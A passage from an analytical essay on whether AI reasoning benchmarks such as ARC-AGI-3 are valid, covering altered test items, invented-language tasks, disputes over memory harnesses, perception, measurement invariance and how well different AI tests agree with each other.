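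On 48 test inputs that each model attempted three times, the model's rule fell into the same class all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases. The overall share of rules in each class barely changed from run to run, so these shares describe a model's general behavior fairly reliably. But a single explanation is a poor predictor of how the model will solve the same item next time.

Kim and Kim prefer changing the item to asking the system for an explanation. If a system's explanation is that it removes the top object because of its position, moving another object to the top should change which one it removes, but recolouring the objects should not. The system's answers to these two altered puzzles test the explanation whether or not it was sincere.

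### Changing a known item

Kim and Kim's proposal combines two kinds of change. Recolouring the objects changes the surface of an item but not the concept needed to solve it, so a solver who has the concept should still succeed. Replacing "big" with "small" in a Winograd schema changes what the item is about, so the answer should change too. A system that passes only the first check may be ignoring the relevant detail, and one that passes only the second may be reacting to irrelevant ones.

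Researchers have used such changes on letter-string analogies, in which the solver sees one string of letters turn into another and has to change a third string in the same way. In 2023, one team found that OpenAI's GPT-3 matched people on these. Beger and colleagues cite later studies in which GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on variations that did not affect people's performance. The "unpuzzles" from 2025 and the altered riddles from 2026 gave similar results.

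However, an altered item may also be harder. Mondorf and colleagues generated puzzles using the same 16 concepts as ConceptARC, but the reasoning models they tested averaged 54% on the original set and 31% on the new one. The original has been public since 2023, so part of the difference may come from contamination. The new puzzles also differ in other ways, such as how the solver shows a count. The original usually uses a separate bar, while the new puzzles use coloured stripes laid over the grid, which Mondorf and colleagues suspect is harder.

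Altering items can also introduce faults. Mondorf and colleagues checked their puzzles by hand and corrected the 6.2% with inconsistent rules or demonstrations that fitted more than one rule.

Giving both versions to people deals with much of this. Suppose people fall from 90% on the original items to 80% on the altered ones, while a model falls from 90% to 60%. The 10 points people lost roughly measure the added difficulty, and the model's additional 20-point loss is the evidence of a cue. Without the human results, all 30 points would look like evidence against the model.

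The same comparison answers the objection that people use shortcuts too. The unintended rules in ConceptARC show that they do, and trick questions mislead both people and models. The fair standard for general reasoning is therefore that a system loses no more accuracy than people do when the cue is removed. Requiring a perfect score on altered items would be too strict.

### Instructions for an invented language

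All of these alterations start from an item that a system might have seen. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, instead wrote tasks for which familiar word patterns would lead to the wrong answer. They wanted to test the claim that language models only reproduce superficial patterns in text. They described the rules of made-up languages in plain English and asked models to use the languages, without giving an example of a correct output.

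In one task, models received a list of letter pairs that are rare in English, such as "qw". When GPT-4o was told to write a story in a language built from these pairs, they made up 57% of the letter pairs in a typical output. When it was given the same list but asked for an ordinary English story, they made up 0.2%. The model therefore produced the pairs because of the instruction, not merely because they appeared in the prompt.

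The hardest tasks involve translating between two invented languages. In one task, the ending "-qw" marks the past tense in the first language and the future tense in the second, and two other endings change meaning in the same way. A model that copies the endings gets every tense wrong. The tasks combine about 15 such rules. A second version has about 17 and uses digits and punctuation, so that the right answer contains no character from the prompt.

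Zimmerman and colleagues tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and two settings of Qwen, with 50 outputs per task. On the first translation task, every model came closer to the answer key than random strings of characters did. Even careless copying might achieve this, because the answer shares characters with the prompt. The second version removes that possibility. On that version, Qwen with its thinking mode on had a median similarity to the answer key of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it sometimes reproduced a key exactly. GPT-4o came next with 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0.

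Contamination is an unlikely explanation. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers and found only one, in unrelated contexts. The exact matches are good evidence that at least one model can follow a set of unfamiliar rules without help from familiar wording. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that their results refute the strong claim that superficial patterns explain everything language models do, but they don't claim that models understand language as people do.

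In the translation tasks, as in the ARC experiment with symbols, models did much worse when they had to express the same kind of relationship in unfamiliar characters. But the second translation task also has more rules, so the characters may not account for the whole difference. The tasks are also very different from human-baseline items, since many people would lose track of 17 rules at once.

### Scoring variants together

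A single pass is weak evidence of whether a system used general reasoning or relied on a narrow cue. Suppose a general reasoner passes an item with probability 0.9, because it occasionally slips, and a system that relies on a cue passes with probability 0.5. A pass is then 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8, times as likely from the general reasoner. If the two kinds of system seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability of general reasoning after one pass is about 64%.

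Several variants of the same item give much stronger evidence if they are independent, meaning that a cue-user that passes one is no more likely to pass the next. The ratios then multiply, so four passes favour the general reasoner by 1.8⁴, or 10.5 to 1, and raise the chance of general reasoning to 91%.

| Variants passed, out of four | Probability for a general reasoner | Probability for a cue-user | What the result favours |
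|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.063 | General reasoning, 10.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.292 | 0.250 | General reasoning, 1.2 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.049 | 0.375 | Cue, 7.7 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.250 | Cue, 69 to 1 |

A single failure cancels nearly all the evidence from the other three passes. Still, requiring all four passes would be too strict for judging a system on one item, because a general reasoner would fall short about a third of the time. Over many items, the two kinds of system would be easy to tell apart, since a general reasoner would pass all four on 66% of items and a system relying on narrow cues would do so on 6%.

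The calculation fails if every variant contains the cue. A cue-user that passes one variant then passes them all, so its chance of four passes is still 0.5. The general reasoner's chance is 0.66, because it has four opportunities to make a mistake. Four passes are therefore only 1.3 times as likely from a general reasoner as from a cue-user, and the three extra items add no evidence of general reasoning.

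In one ConceptARC puzzle about overlapping shapes, the solver has to find the shape at the bottom. Claude instead chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, which works because a shape under others is partly hidden. Beger and colleagues found that this rule gives the right answer for all three of the puzzle's test inputs, so scoring them together would not have exposed it. A variant with a solid shape at the bottom and a shape full of holes above it would expose the rule.

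Designers who know which cue they are worried about can do better than using independent items. For example, passing both sentences of a Winograd schema rules out a program that ignores the special word, because changing that word changes the correct answer. Two items written to break a particular cue can therefore be more useful than four written without one in mind.

In Mondorf and colleagues' tests with variants, the best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the test inputs right. If it had had an independent 63% chance on each input, it would have solved all ten inputs for about 1% of the puzzles. It did so for 23%, and it solved at least one input for 93%. Its successes were concentrated in certain puzzles, as one would expect if it had found a reliable rule for some and an unreliable one for others.

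For the remaining 70% of the puzzles, the model solved some inputs and failed others. Mondorf and colleagues take this as a sign that models struggle to apply a rule consistently. Faulty puzzles probably explain little of it, because the tested models between them solved all ten inputs for 69% of the puzzles. Slips may explain more, since a solver that has the right rule but miscopies one grid in ten on average would complete all ten inputs only 35% of the time. To find out how many slips are normal for a solver that understands the rule, researchers would have to give people all ten inputs as well.

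## How systems fail for reasons other than reasoning

A system can have the ability a puzzle tests and still fail, for example by working out the rule and then miscopying one cell of the answer. Ability is what a system can do under suitable conditions, while performance is what it does in a particular test. Good performance is evidence of the ability if the system took no shortcut, but bad performance shows only that the system failed under those conditions.

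Researchers can test whether the conditions caused a failure by changing them and keeping the item the same. If the system then passes, it already had the ability, unless the change also gave away part of the solution. For example, printing an exam in larger type gives nothing away, but adding a hint does. Much of the dispute over ARC-AGI-3 is about whether a better harness only improves the conditions or also gives away part of the solution.

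### Seeing the game, answering and running out of moves

People playing ARC-AGI-3 see a coloured picture and can pick out the objects at a glance. Models normally get each frame as text, with a symbol for each of its 4,096 cells. Vertically adjacent cells in the picture are at least 64 symbols apart in the text.

People and models also give their answers differently. A person clicks on an object with a mouse, whereas a model has to give its column and row as numbers from 0 to 63, so it can choose the right object but miss it by miscounting. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, the harness accepts free text or a structured reply with exactly one action, and it prompts the model again if a structured reply is invalid, so formatting errors should do little harm. But a model that has planned ten moves has to send them one at a time and retain the plan between them.

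The limit on actions may matter more than the ARC Prize Foundation assumes. It stops a system that has used five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible because such slow play earns almost nothing. But a system that cannot finish a level never reaches the later ones, which carry more weight. Suppose a system is slow to understand a new mechanic and needs six times the baseline on the second of six levels, but matches the baseline on the other five. It would score about 91% without the limit and 5% with it. This pattern is plausible, since ARC Prize observes that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

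Cost can also end a test early. ARC Prize's testing policy caps each run at $10,000. The foundation evidently makes exceptions, because every run it lists for GPT-6 Astra cost more than $17,000.

### What the official harness discarded

At the launch in March 2026, Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on the hidden games, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.40%, GPT 5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. All four models were told in the same few lines of instructions that they were playing a game, that the goal was to win and that their whole reply would carry over to the next turn. They were not told that their private reasoning, the thinking they do before replying, would not carry over.

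In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the hidden games. The company found the score puzzling because the same model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI discovered that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see earlier moves and its brief notes on them, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.

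The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, or about 42 frames at one character per cell. The human baseline for the public games averages nearly 700 moves per game, so a model that took that many moves would lose most of its history, including the early levels that teach the rules.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarises old parts of a long conversation instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens (word fragments). In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six with these settings.

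Neither setting contains anything about ARC's games, so the result is good evidence that the official test understated the model's ability. OpenAI published only the combined effect, so it's unclear how much each setting contributed. Lost memory can't fully explain the model's errors, because it still scored well below 100% with its memory restored.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just scored. The two scores come from different harnesses and different sets of games, since OpenAI used the public games and the official scores come from the hidden ones. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public games (13.3%) than on the hidden ones (7.8%). This fits *ARC-AGI-3*, which describes the hidden games as harder, although the foundation's current testing policy describes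 the public games as harder.

### One model, two harnesses

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the visible notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves private reasoning between moves in a form ARC Prize cannot read, and it compacts long conversations. ARC Prize does not give models code tools with either harness unless it says so.

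ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before replying:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
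| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Effort matters a great deal with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. One plausible reason is that a model without its earlier reasoning has to reconstruct the game before every move, and more thinking helps it do that.

Oddly, the bottom two rows show that with the Standard harness the model did better with no reasoning effort than with a little. A model that does not reason privately may do more of its reasoning in the reply, which it can keep, but this is only a guess. Chance may also have contributed, because ARC Prize uses a single run for each score. The bottom row also suggests that, at least at that setting, the Provider Adapter helps mainly by handling the conversation history better. If the model did no private reasoning,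 there was none to preserve, so preserved reasoning cannot explain the gain of more than 60 points.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

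That improvement is still enormous, and better memory features cannot explain it, but it may partly reflect better note-taking. ARC Prize found that Astra's notes were unusually precise and dense. For each game, the model invented a shorthand to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves should come next. A model that reasoned equally well but wrote vaguer notes would do worse with this harness.

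### Which harness matches the human test

ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game, and that a future AGI should manage with it. Deciding what to write down is arguably part of intelligence. A common interface also makes it easier to compare models from different companies. OpenAI replies that its models learned to work with access to their earlier reasoning and that customers use them that way, so tests should use the same settings.

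A common interface can still suit some models better than others. According to The Decoder, part of the dispute in July was whether the foundation had tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an older OpenAI interface that lacked features already available for Claude. If it had, OpenAI's model would have been at a disadvantage even though the models were nominally treated the same.

The foundation's testing policy offers another standard. It aims to replicate the same procedure for every test-taker, human or AI, so that nobody benefits from extra information or strategy. The table compares the two harnesses with what the human testers had:

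| | Human testers | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier thoughts | Their own memory | Only what the model wrote in its notes | Private reasoning, with compaction of long conversations |
| Written notes | No scratch pad | Yes | Yes, as part of the conversation |
| Code tools | None | None by default | None by default |

The Provider Adapter is closer to the human test in the respect that matters most here, because the human testers also kept their thoughts from one key press to the next. The match is imperfect because a model can reread the exact text of a recent frame, while a person remembers only roughly what the screen looked like.

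The human equivalent of the Standard harness would be a relay in which a new player takes over after every move and gets only the previous players' notes and a record of recent moves. Untrained people would probably do much worse in this relay than they did in San Francisco. Running it would give a fairer human baseline for the Standard scores. Without that baseline, the scores are useful for comparing how well models manage with notes, but a low score is weak evidence that a model reasons less well than people.

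Chollet accepted part of OpenAI's argument in July. The Decoder reports that he ruled out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allowed general-purpose settings available to every customer. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if the settings and costs are clear. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels them.

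### Harnesses made for particular games

Chollet's distinction excludes harnesses like the one from Duke University. With that harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. The foundation had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, and then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. Results tended to be very good or very bad.

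Opus 4.6's score of 97.1% shows that it could play that game with enough support, but not whether the decisive help was memory, code or strategy from the harness's designers. Its 0.0% on the other game could mean that the harness was unsuitable or that the game was beyond the model.

At the extreme, a harness can achieve a perfect score without any contribution from the model. To demonstrate this, the foundation released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

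A harness can overfit to particular games even when a model writes it. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, had models build their own harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, try them on five public games and revise them twice without human help. The 27 runs covered nine combinations of model and reasoning effort. The revisions raised the average score by 8.4 points on those five games but by only 2.8 points (95% interval −1.4 to 7.4) on 20 other public games.

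Lehmann and Vahdati also ran one finished harness ten times on the same 20 games, and its scores had a standard deviation of 4.0 points. If the Standard harness is about as variable, the 3.4-point gap between Astra's two best Standard scores could easily be due to chance.

### Whether perception limits the scores

Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, argues that models fail at ARC-AGI-3 mainly because they misperceive the games, and that their planning is adequate. In one experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro played the first level of a public game with the frames presented in different ways:

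| What the model got | Moves used |
|---|---|
| A grid of numbers | 200 to 300, without finishing |
| A picture | 12 to 24 |
| A picture and a description of the layout | 12 |
| The same, with the ability to run code | 6 |

The human baseline for the level is about 10 moves. The difference between the numbers and the picture is striking, but Banwait ran only one trial on one level, so luck in exploring the maze could explain some of it.

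In another experiment, the model ran out of moves on a harder level when it had only screenshots. It finished in six moves once it also had a written explanation of what the objects did and how they were related. Banwait concludes that faulty perception had caused the failure. But the explanation gave away rules that players are supposed to discover, and discovering them is a large part of the reasoning that the game tests. The experiment shows that the model could plan once it knew the rules, but not whether it had failed to see the objects or failed to work out what they did.

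Banwait also built a system called Sarbloh, which includes software that identifies the objects in each frame and describes how they are arranged. On the public games, Sarbloh scored 63.5% with this software and 59.4% without it, but it completed 138 levels with the software and 143 without it. The two runs differed in other ways, and Banwait cautions that the comparison is not "a measured effect of perception". Even without the software, the system saw a picture of each frame, so the result is weak evidence about models that get only text.

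The ARC Prize Foundation disagrees, citing Opus 4.6's 97.1% as clear evidence that models can perceive the frames. That evidence is also weak, because the Duke harness let the model analyse the grids with code. Astra's results are more convincing because it scored nearly 100% with the Provider Adapter, which changes how a model remembers a game but adds no software for identifying objects. Perception is therefore not a serious obstacle for the strongest models, though it may be for weaker ones. A proper test would give the same model text and pictures in the same harness, on many games and with several runs of each.

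### Later scores and ARC-AGI-4

The gap between harnesses persisted in newer models. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report from December, gives these scores:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by 20.5 points with the Standard harness and by 2.5 points with the Provider Adapter. Most of the apparent difference therefore depends on how the models perform without their usual memory features.

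The foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal says it hopes to launch in the first quarter of 2027. The test is supposed to require inventing ideas as well as applying known ones.

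## Whether a test that is valid for people is valid for AI systems

A system's score on grid puzzles is direct evidence only about grid puzzles, even if the system takes no shortcut and has a fair harness. To support a claim about reasoning in general, the score has to predict how the system will do on other problems. People's scores on mental tests predict their performance on other problems fairly well, because scores on different tests are correlated, the pattern that led Spearman to propose *g*.

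Suppose scores on a puzzle test and a test of legal reasoning correlate at 0.5. People who score one standard deviation above average on the puzzles will, on average, score half a standard deviation above average on the legal test. If scores follow a bell curve, each of them has a 72% chance of scoring above average on the legal test. A short puzzle test therefore provides some information about abilities it does not test.

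In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) warns that when people hear that a language model reasons well, they assume it also has the abilities that accompany reasoning in people, such as a good memory.

Puzzle scores predict people's other abilities partly because hardly anyone has spent years practising that kind of puzzle. Someone who had would score highly, but their score would be a poor guide to their other abilities. For an AI system, such practice may be normal. The small network that Mondorf and colleagues trained on ARC-style puzzles did well on them and could do nothing else. General-purpose models can do far more than that network, but only data from models can show how well their puzzle scores predict their other abilities.

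### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance between two groups if members of equal ability have the same chances of each result, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give a formal definition, which in slightly simplified notation is:

F(*X* | *ξ*, group) = F(*X* | *ξ*)

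*X* stands for the results on the items, *ξ* for the ability, and F for the probabilities of the different results. The equation means that once you know someone's ability, also knowing their group doesn't help you predict their results.

Here is an invented test that fails this condition. It has ten number puzzles and ten mazes, and 60% of people solve each item. A model solves every number puzzle and no mazes:

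| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Each number puzzle | 60% | 100% |
| Each maze | 60% | 0% |
| Whole test, 10 number puzzles and 10 mazes | 60% | 50% |
| Whole test, 15 number puzzles and 5 mazes | 60% | 75% |

On the original test, the model seems slightly less able than the average person. A person who scored 50% would probably solve about half of any new mazes, but the model will solve none. No single level of ability explains the model's results, because a person with an even chance of solving each item would get all the number puzzles right and all the mazes wrong only about once in a million attempts.

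The last row shows that the comparison with people also depends on the mix of items. Replacing five mazes with number puzzles leaves the human average unchanged but moves the model's score from below that average to above it. The designers can't use the human data to decide which mix is right, because people find both kinds of item equally hard. Real tests have arbitrary mixes too. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU contains 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions, although nobody has shown that law is the better indicator of general intelligence.

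Researchers sometimes accept a weaker condition, which allows items to be easier for one group as long as extra ability improves the result on each item by the same amount in both groups. Checking either condition requires results from many systems, because a single system's results can't show how performance changes with ability.

The clearest published failures come from personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises earlier work in which three language models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Their answers also did not group into five separate traits, as people's answers to the same questionnaire do.

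Average scores can hide such a failure. Suppose a model answers 4 on a five-point scale to both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". The second item is reverse-scored, so its 4 becomes a 2 and the model averages 3. Sühr and colleagues cite human averages between 2.89 and 3.66, so the model's score would look normal even though its answers contradict each other. They compare this to a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

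Scores on attitude questionnaires can also fail to reflect how a model behaves. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality that psychologists had developed for people. The scores did not match the models' behaviour in realistic tasks, and some correlated negatively with it. Puzzles are less vulnerable to this problem because a system can't solve one just by describing itself favourably, but puzzle scores also need to be checked against behaviour in other tasks.

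### Whether people and models find the same items hard

If a test measured one ability in the same way in people and models, items that are harder for people should generally be harder for models too. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026) compared American adults with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 100 puzzles. The puzzles were of five kinds, with 20 of each, including mazes and number puzzles that involve combining four numbers to make 24. Both people and models could solve the puzzles reliably, so Wang and colleagues measured difficulty by effort, using time taken for people and the number of reasoning tokens for models.

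| Correlation of difficulty | Among puzzles of the same kind | Among all 100 puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Between people and a model | 0.59 to 0.72 | −0.51 to −0.32 |
| Between two models | 0.60 to 0.72 | 0.76 to 0.88 |

People and models largely agreed about which mazes were harder, but they disagreed about which kinds of puzzle were hard. Number puzzles took people the most effort and every model the least. Mazes took the models the most effort, while people found them easier than average. This is a milder version of the invented test. Effort is only a rough substitute for solve rate, though, because solvers don't necessarily get a puzzle wrong more often when it takes longer.

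*LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which compares children with AI models that can read images, found that across six tasks, the ones that were harder for children tended to be harder for models. Within a task, the correlations between item difficulty for children and for models were mostly positive but small. Children did relatively better at addition and models at fractions. In mental rotation, flat shapes were easier for children and solid shapes were easier for models.

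Agreement can therefore fail between kinds of puzzle, within a kind or both, and researchers can't tell in advance which it will be. Other comparisons have mostly found weak agreement:

- *RIDE* (2025) estimated the difficulty of 2,000 mathematics problems from the answers of 35 models. The estimates correlated at 0.34 with human ratings of difficulty.
- *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports correlations of 0.28 to 0.42 between human difficulty and models' results on word puzzles.
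- *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found little or no positive correlation on most of its datasets.
- *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025) compared accuracy on 18 analogies. Only one combination of model and prompt had a statistically significant correlation with people (0.53), and it used the smallest model.

Noise makes these correlations look weaker than they are. If the human measure has a reliability of 0.6 and the model measure 0.8, a true correlation of 0.6 will appear as 0.6 × √(0.6 × 0.8), or about 0.42. Some studies also used ratings of how hard an item should be for people, which may differ from how many people solve it. Perfect measurement would probably raise most of the figures, but it would not make Wang and colleagues' negative correlations positive.

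If the questions that are hard for people were also hard for AI models, exam designers could try out new exams on models instead of people. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) tested 18 models for this purpose and found none reliable enough.

Solve rates show a similar pattern. In *CREATE* (2026), people and eleven models attempted 80 picture puzzles that test word association. At least one person and at least one model solved 30 of them. People alone solved 26, models alone solved 9, and nobody solved 15. That overlap of 30 is only slightly more than the 27 or so expected if human and model success were unrelated. On the Dutch word puzzles in *The Shared Word*, models generally did better on the puzzles that more people had solved, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human attempts had failed.

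Requiring that a minimum share of people can solve each item controls the test's difficulty only for people. If the minimum is 80%, every item is easy for people, but the items could range from trivial to impossible for a particular AI system.

A system that solves half of the items that people solve is not necessarily halfway to human reasoning, because it might have scored 10% or 90% on a different set of items that people find equally easy. Comparing the system's results with people's on the same items is still enough to support the claim that the system cannot do something most people can.

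### Which AI tests agree with each other

Human data may not show what a test measures in AI systems, but scores from many systems might. Two tests of the same ability should rank systems similarly (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should agree less (discriminant validity). Test designers rarely check either. Only 35.2% of the articles in Bean and colleagues' review compared a new test with existing tests of something similar.

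Desai and colleagues ran both checks on 56 tests, which they grouped by what the tests' makers claimed to measure. Seventeen tests covered four abilities, including reasoning and knowledge, and 39 covered seven safety properties, such as refusing harmful requests. They gave 53 models up to 1,000 items from each test and correlated the models' rankings across tests. Eight tests barely separated the models or had formatting problems, so the main analysis used the other 48.

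Tests of the same ability agreed well, but tests of different abilities often agreed just as well, except for tests of summarising. A model's rank on a knowledge test predicted its rank on a reasoning test about as well as another reasoning test did.

Desai and colleagues confirmed this with individual answers. They hid some of the models' answers on a pair of tests and predicted whether each was right, giving each model either one ability for both tests or a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had received a higher predicted probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. Using separate abilities raised this chance by an average of 0.011 for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test, and by 0.016 for two reasoning tests. By this measure, reasoning tests differed from knowledge tests no more than they differed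 from each other.

The method can distinguish between tests when models perform differently on them. Tests of refusing harmful requests and tests of refusing harmless ones ranked the models in nearly opposite orders, as their designers would expect. But the rankings from many safety tests with the same stated purpose agreed only weakly. When scored by accuracy, BBQ, a test of bias, agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model can miss this because it relies on a stereotype or because it reasons badly.

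In an analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, a shared marking format predicted agreement between tests about twice as strongly as a shared purpose did. Two reasoning tests may therefore agree partly because both are multiple-choice.

These results mean that a high rank on a reasoning test is weak evidence of reasoning in particular. They don't show that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in models. The open models alone ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and such a range could make scores on nearly all ability tests correlate. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability. They also left out tests that take more than one turn, such as the games in ARC-AGI-3.

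### What the common factor measures in models

Strong correlations between test scores suggest that models have a common factor, like *g* in people. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes two earlier studies that looked for one. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and others studied 29 models and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac studied 591 models and found an average correlation of 0.73. A single factor accounted for 65.6% of the differences in results, and they called this factor "Artificial General Ability".

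The factor could reflect size, since larger models tend to do better at almost everything. This invented example shows how size alone can make two tests agree:

| Model | Size | Knowledge test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small | 28% | 22% |
| B | Small | 22% | 28% |
| C | Large | 78% | 72% |
| D | Large | 72% | 78% |

Across all four models, puzzle and knowledge scores correlate at 0.97, but between models of the same size, the model that scores higher on puzzles scores lower on knowledge. Someone comparing two large models would therefore be wrong to treat the puzzle score as a sign of general ability.

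In Ilić and Gignac's data, the number of parameters explained a substantial share of the variation in the common factor, about 25%. Training effort may account for some of the rest, because a developer with more money can use more text, train for longer and provide practice on more kinds of problem. All of these could raise many scores together without giving the model one ability that it uses on every test.

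*Quantifying construct validity* proposes a statistical model in which an AI system's size influences several separate abilities, which influence its test scores. This model fit public results on BIG-Bench Hard better than the standard factor model did, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted results on tests left out of the fitting better than a method based on how performance grows with scale.

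Correcting for model size does not show that the common factor is unreal, because larger models might score higher by reasoning better. The correction would then remove the ability the tests were meant to measure. Correlations alone can't show whether this is so. A more direct check would be to train one of two identical models on puzzles and see whether its other scores also rise. If only the puzzle scores rise, puzzle tests will stop predicting other abilities once developers start training for them.

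The available models also pose a statistical problem because they are not a sample from a stable population. Developers may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and each generation soon replaces the last. A factor found among the models of 2024 may not describe those of 2026.

### What would make a test of reasoning valid

Freiesleben argues that a word like "reasoning" gets its meaning from a network of relations to tasks and other abilities. This is the nomological account of validity, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. Researchers would first state the relations they expect, for example that reasoning should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. They would then build tests of narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence or completing a logical argument, and combine the results into a reasoning score. Finally, they would check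 whether the scores of many models show the expected relations, and revise the tests or the network if they don't. Freiesleben would start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory because it fits what people mean by reasoning, but accepts that models may need a different network.

Freiesleben prefers this account to two others. On the causal account, defended by the psychologist Denny Borsboom, a test is valid only if the ability being tested exists and causes the scores. Freiesleben considers this too demanding for language models, since researchers studying their inner workings have so far explained mostly narrow behaviours. On the inferential account, developed by Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from scores. Freiesleben thinks this account explains too little about what reasoning is.

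Borsboom objects that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." The example with small and large models supports him, because differences in model size can produce a correlation that one might mistake for a shared ability. Desai and colleagues' results also show how hard the account is to apply. If reasoning tests correlate with knowledge tests as strongly as with each other, either the tests are bad or the two abilities are not separate in models. Freiesleben would usually doubt the tests first. That is sensible while tests are immature, but a researcher who always blamed the tests could never discover that the network was wrong.

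Sühr and colleagues go further, arguing that it is an error to treat a model's score on a human test as a measurement of a human trait unless researchers have shown that the test works the same way for models. They want new tests based on traits defined for AI systems, some of which might overlap with human ones. Evidence from personality questionnaires strongly supports their position, and evidence from puzzles partly supports it, since difficulty for people and difficulty for models often match moderately but sometimes not at all. Their argument rules out reading a comparison between models and people as a measurement of one shared trait, but it still allows human baselines, because they accept that the comparison can show what models are capable of.

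Burnell and colleagues propose a battery that would rely less on using one test to predict results on another. It measures ten faculties directly, including memory, attention and social cognition, each with a human baseline and several hidden tasks in different formats. The battery would reveal a poor memory in a model with excellent reasoning, which a puzzle test might miss. Varying the formats also addresses the problem that Desai and colleagues found with marking. But Burnell and colleagues say that several faculties, including learning and attention, still lack good tests. Even a complete battery would need evidence that its reasoning tasks predict success on other reasoning tasks.

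The ARC Prize Foundation argues that progress on test items signals progress towards general intelligence if the items are unlike anything in a system's training and untrained people can solve them. This argument does not require a theory of how abilities correlate in models, but it does require the items to be novel to the system. The foundation itself says that training on masses of similar puzzles has undermined that novelty for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

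### What it means to saturate ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* describes ARC-AGI-1 as the only benchmark of its time to identify precisely when leading AI systems began to show fluid reasoning. For years, language models improved on other tests as they grew larger but still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1, until o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer. Reasoning models later powered coding tools that many companies use, and the paper sees this as confirmation of what ARC-AGI-1 had shown.

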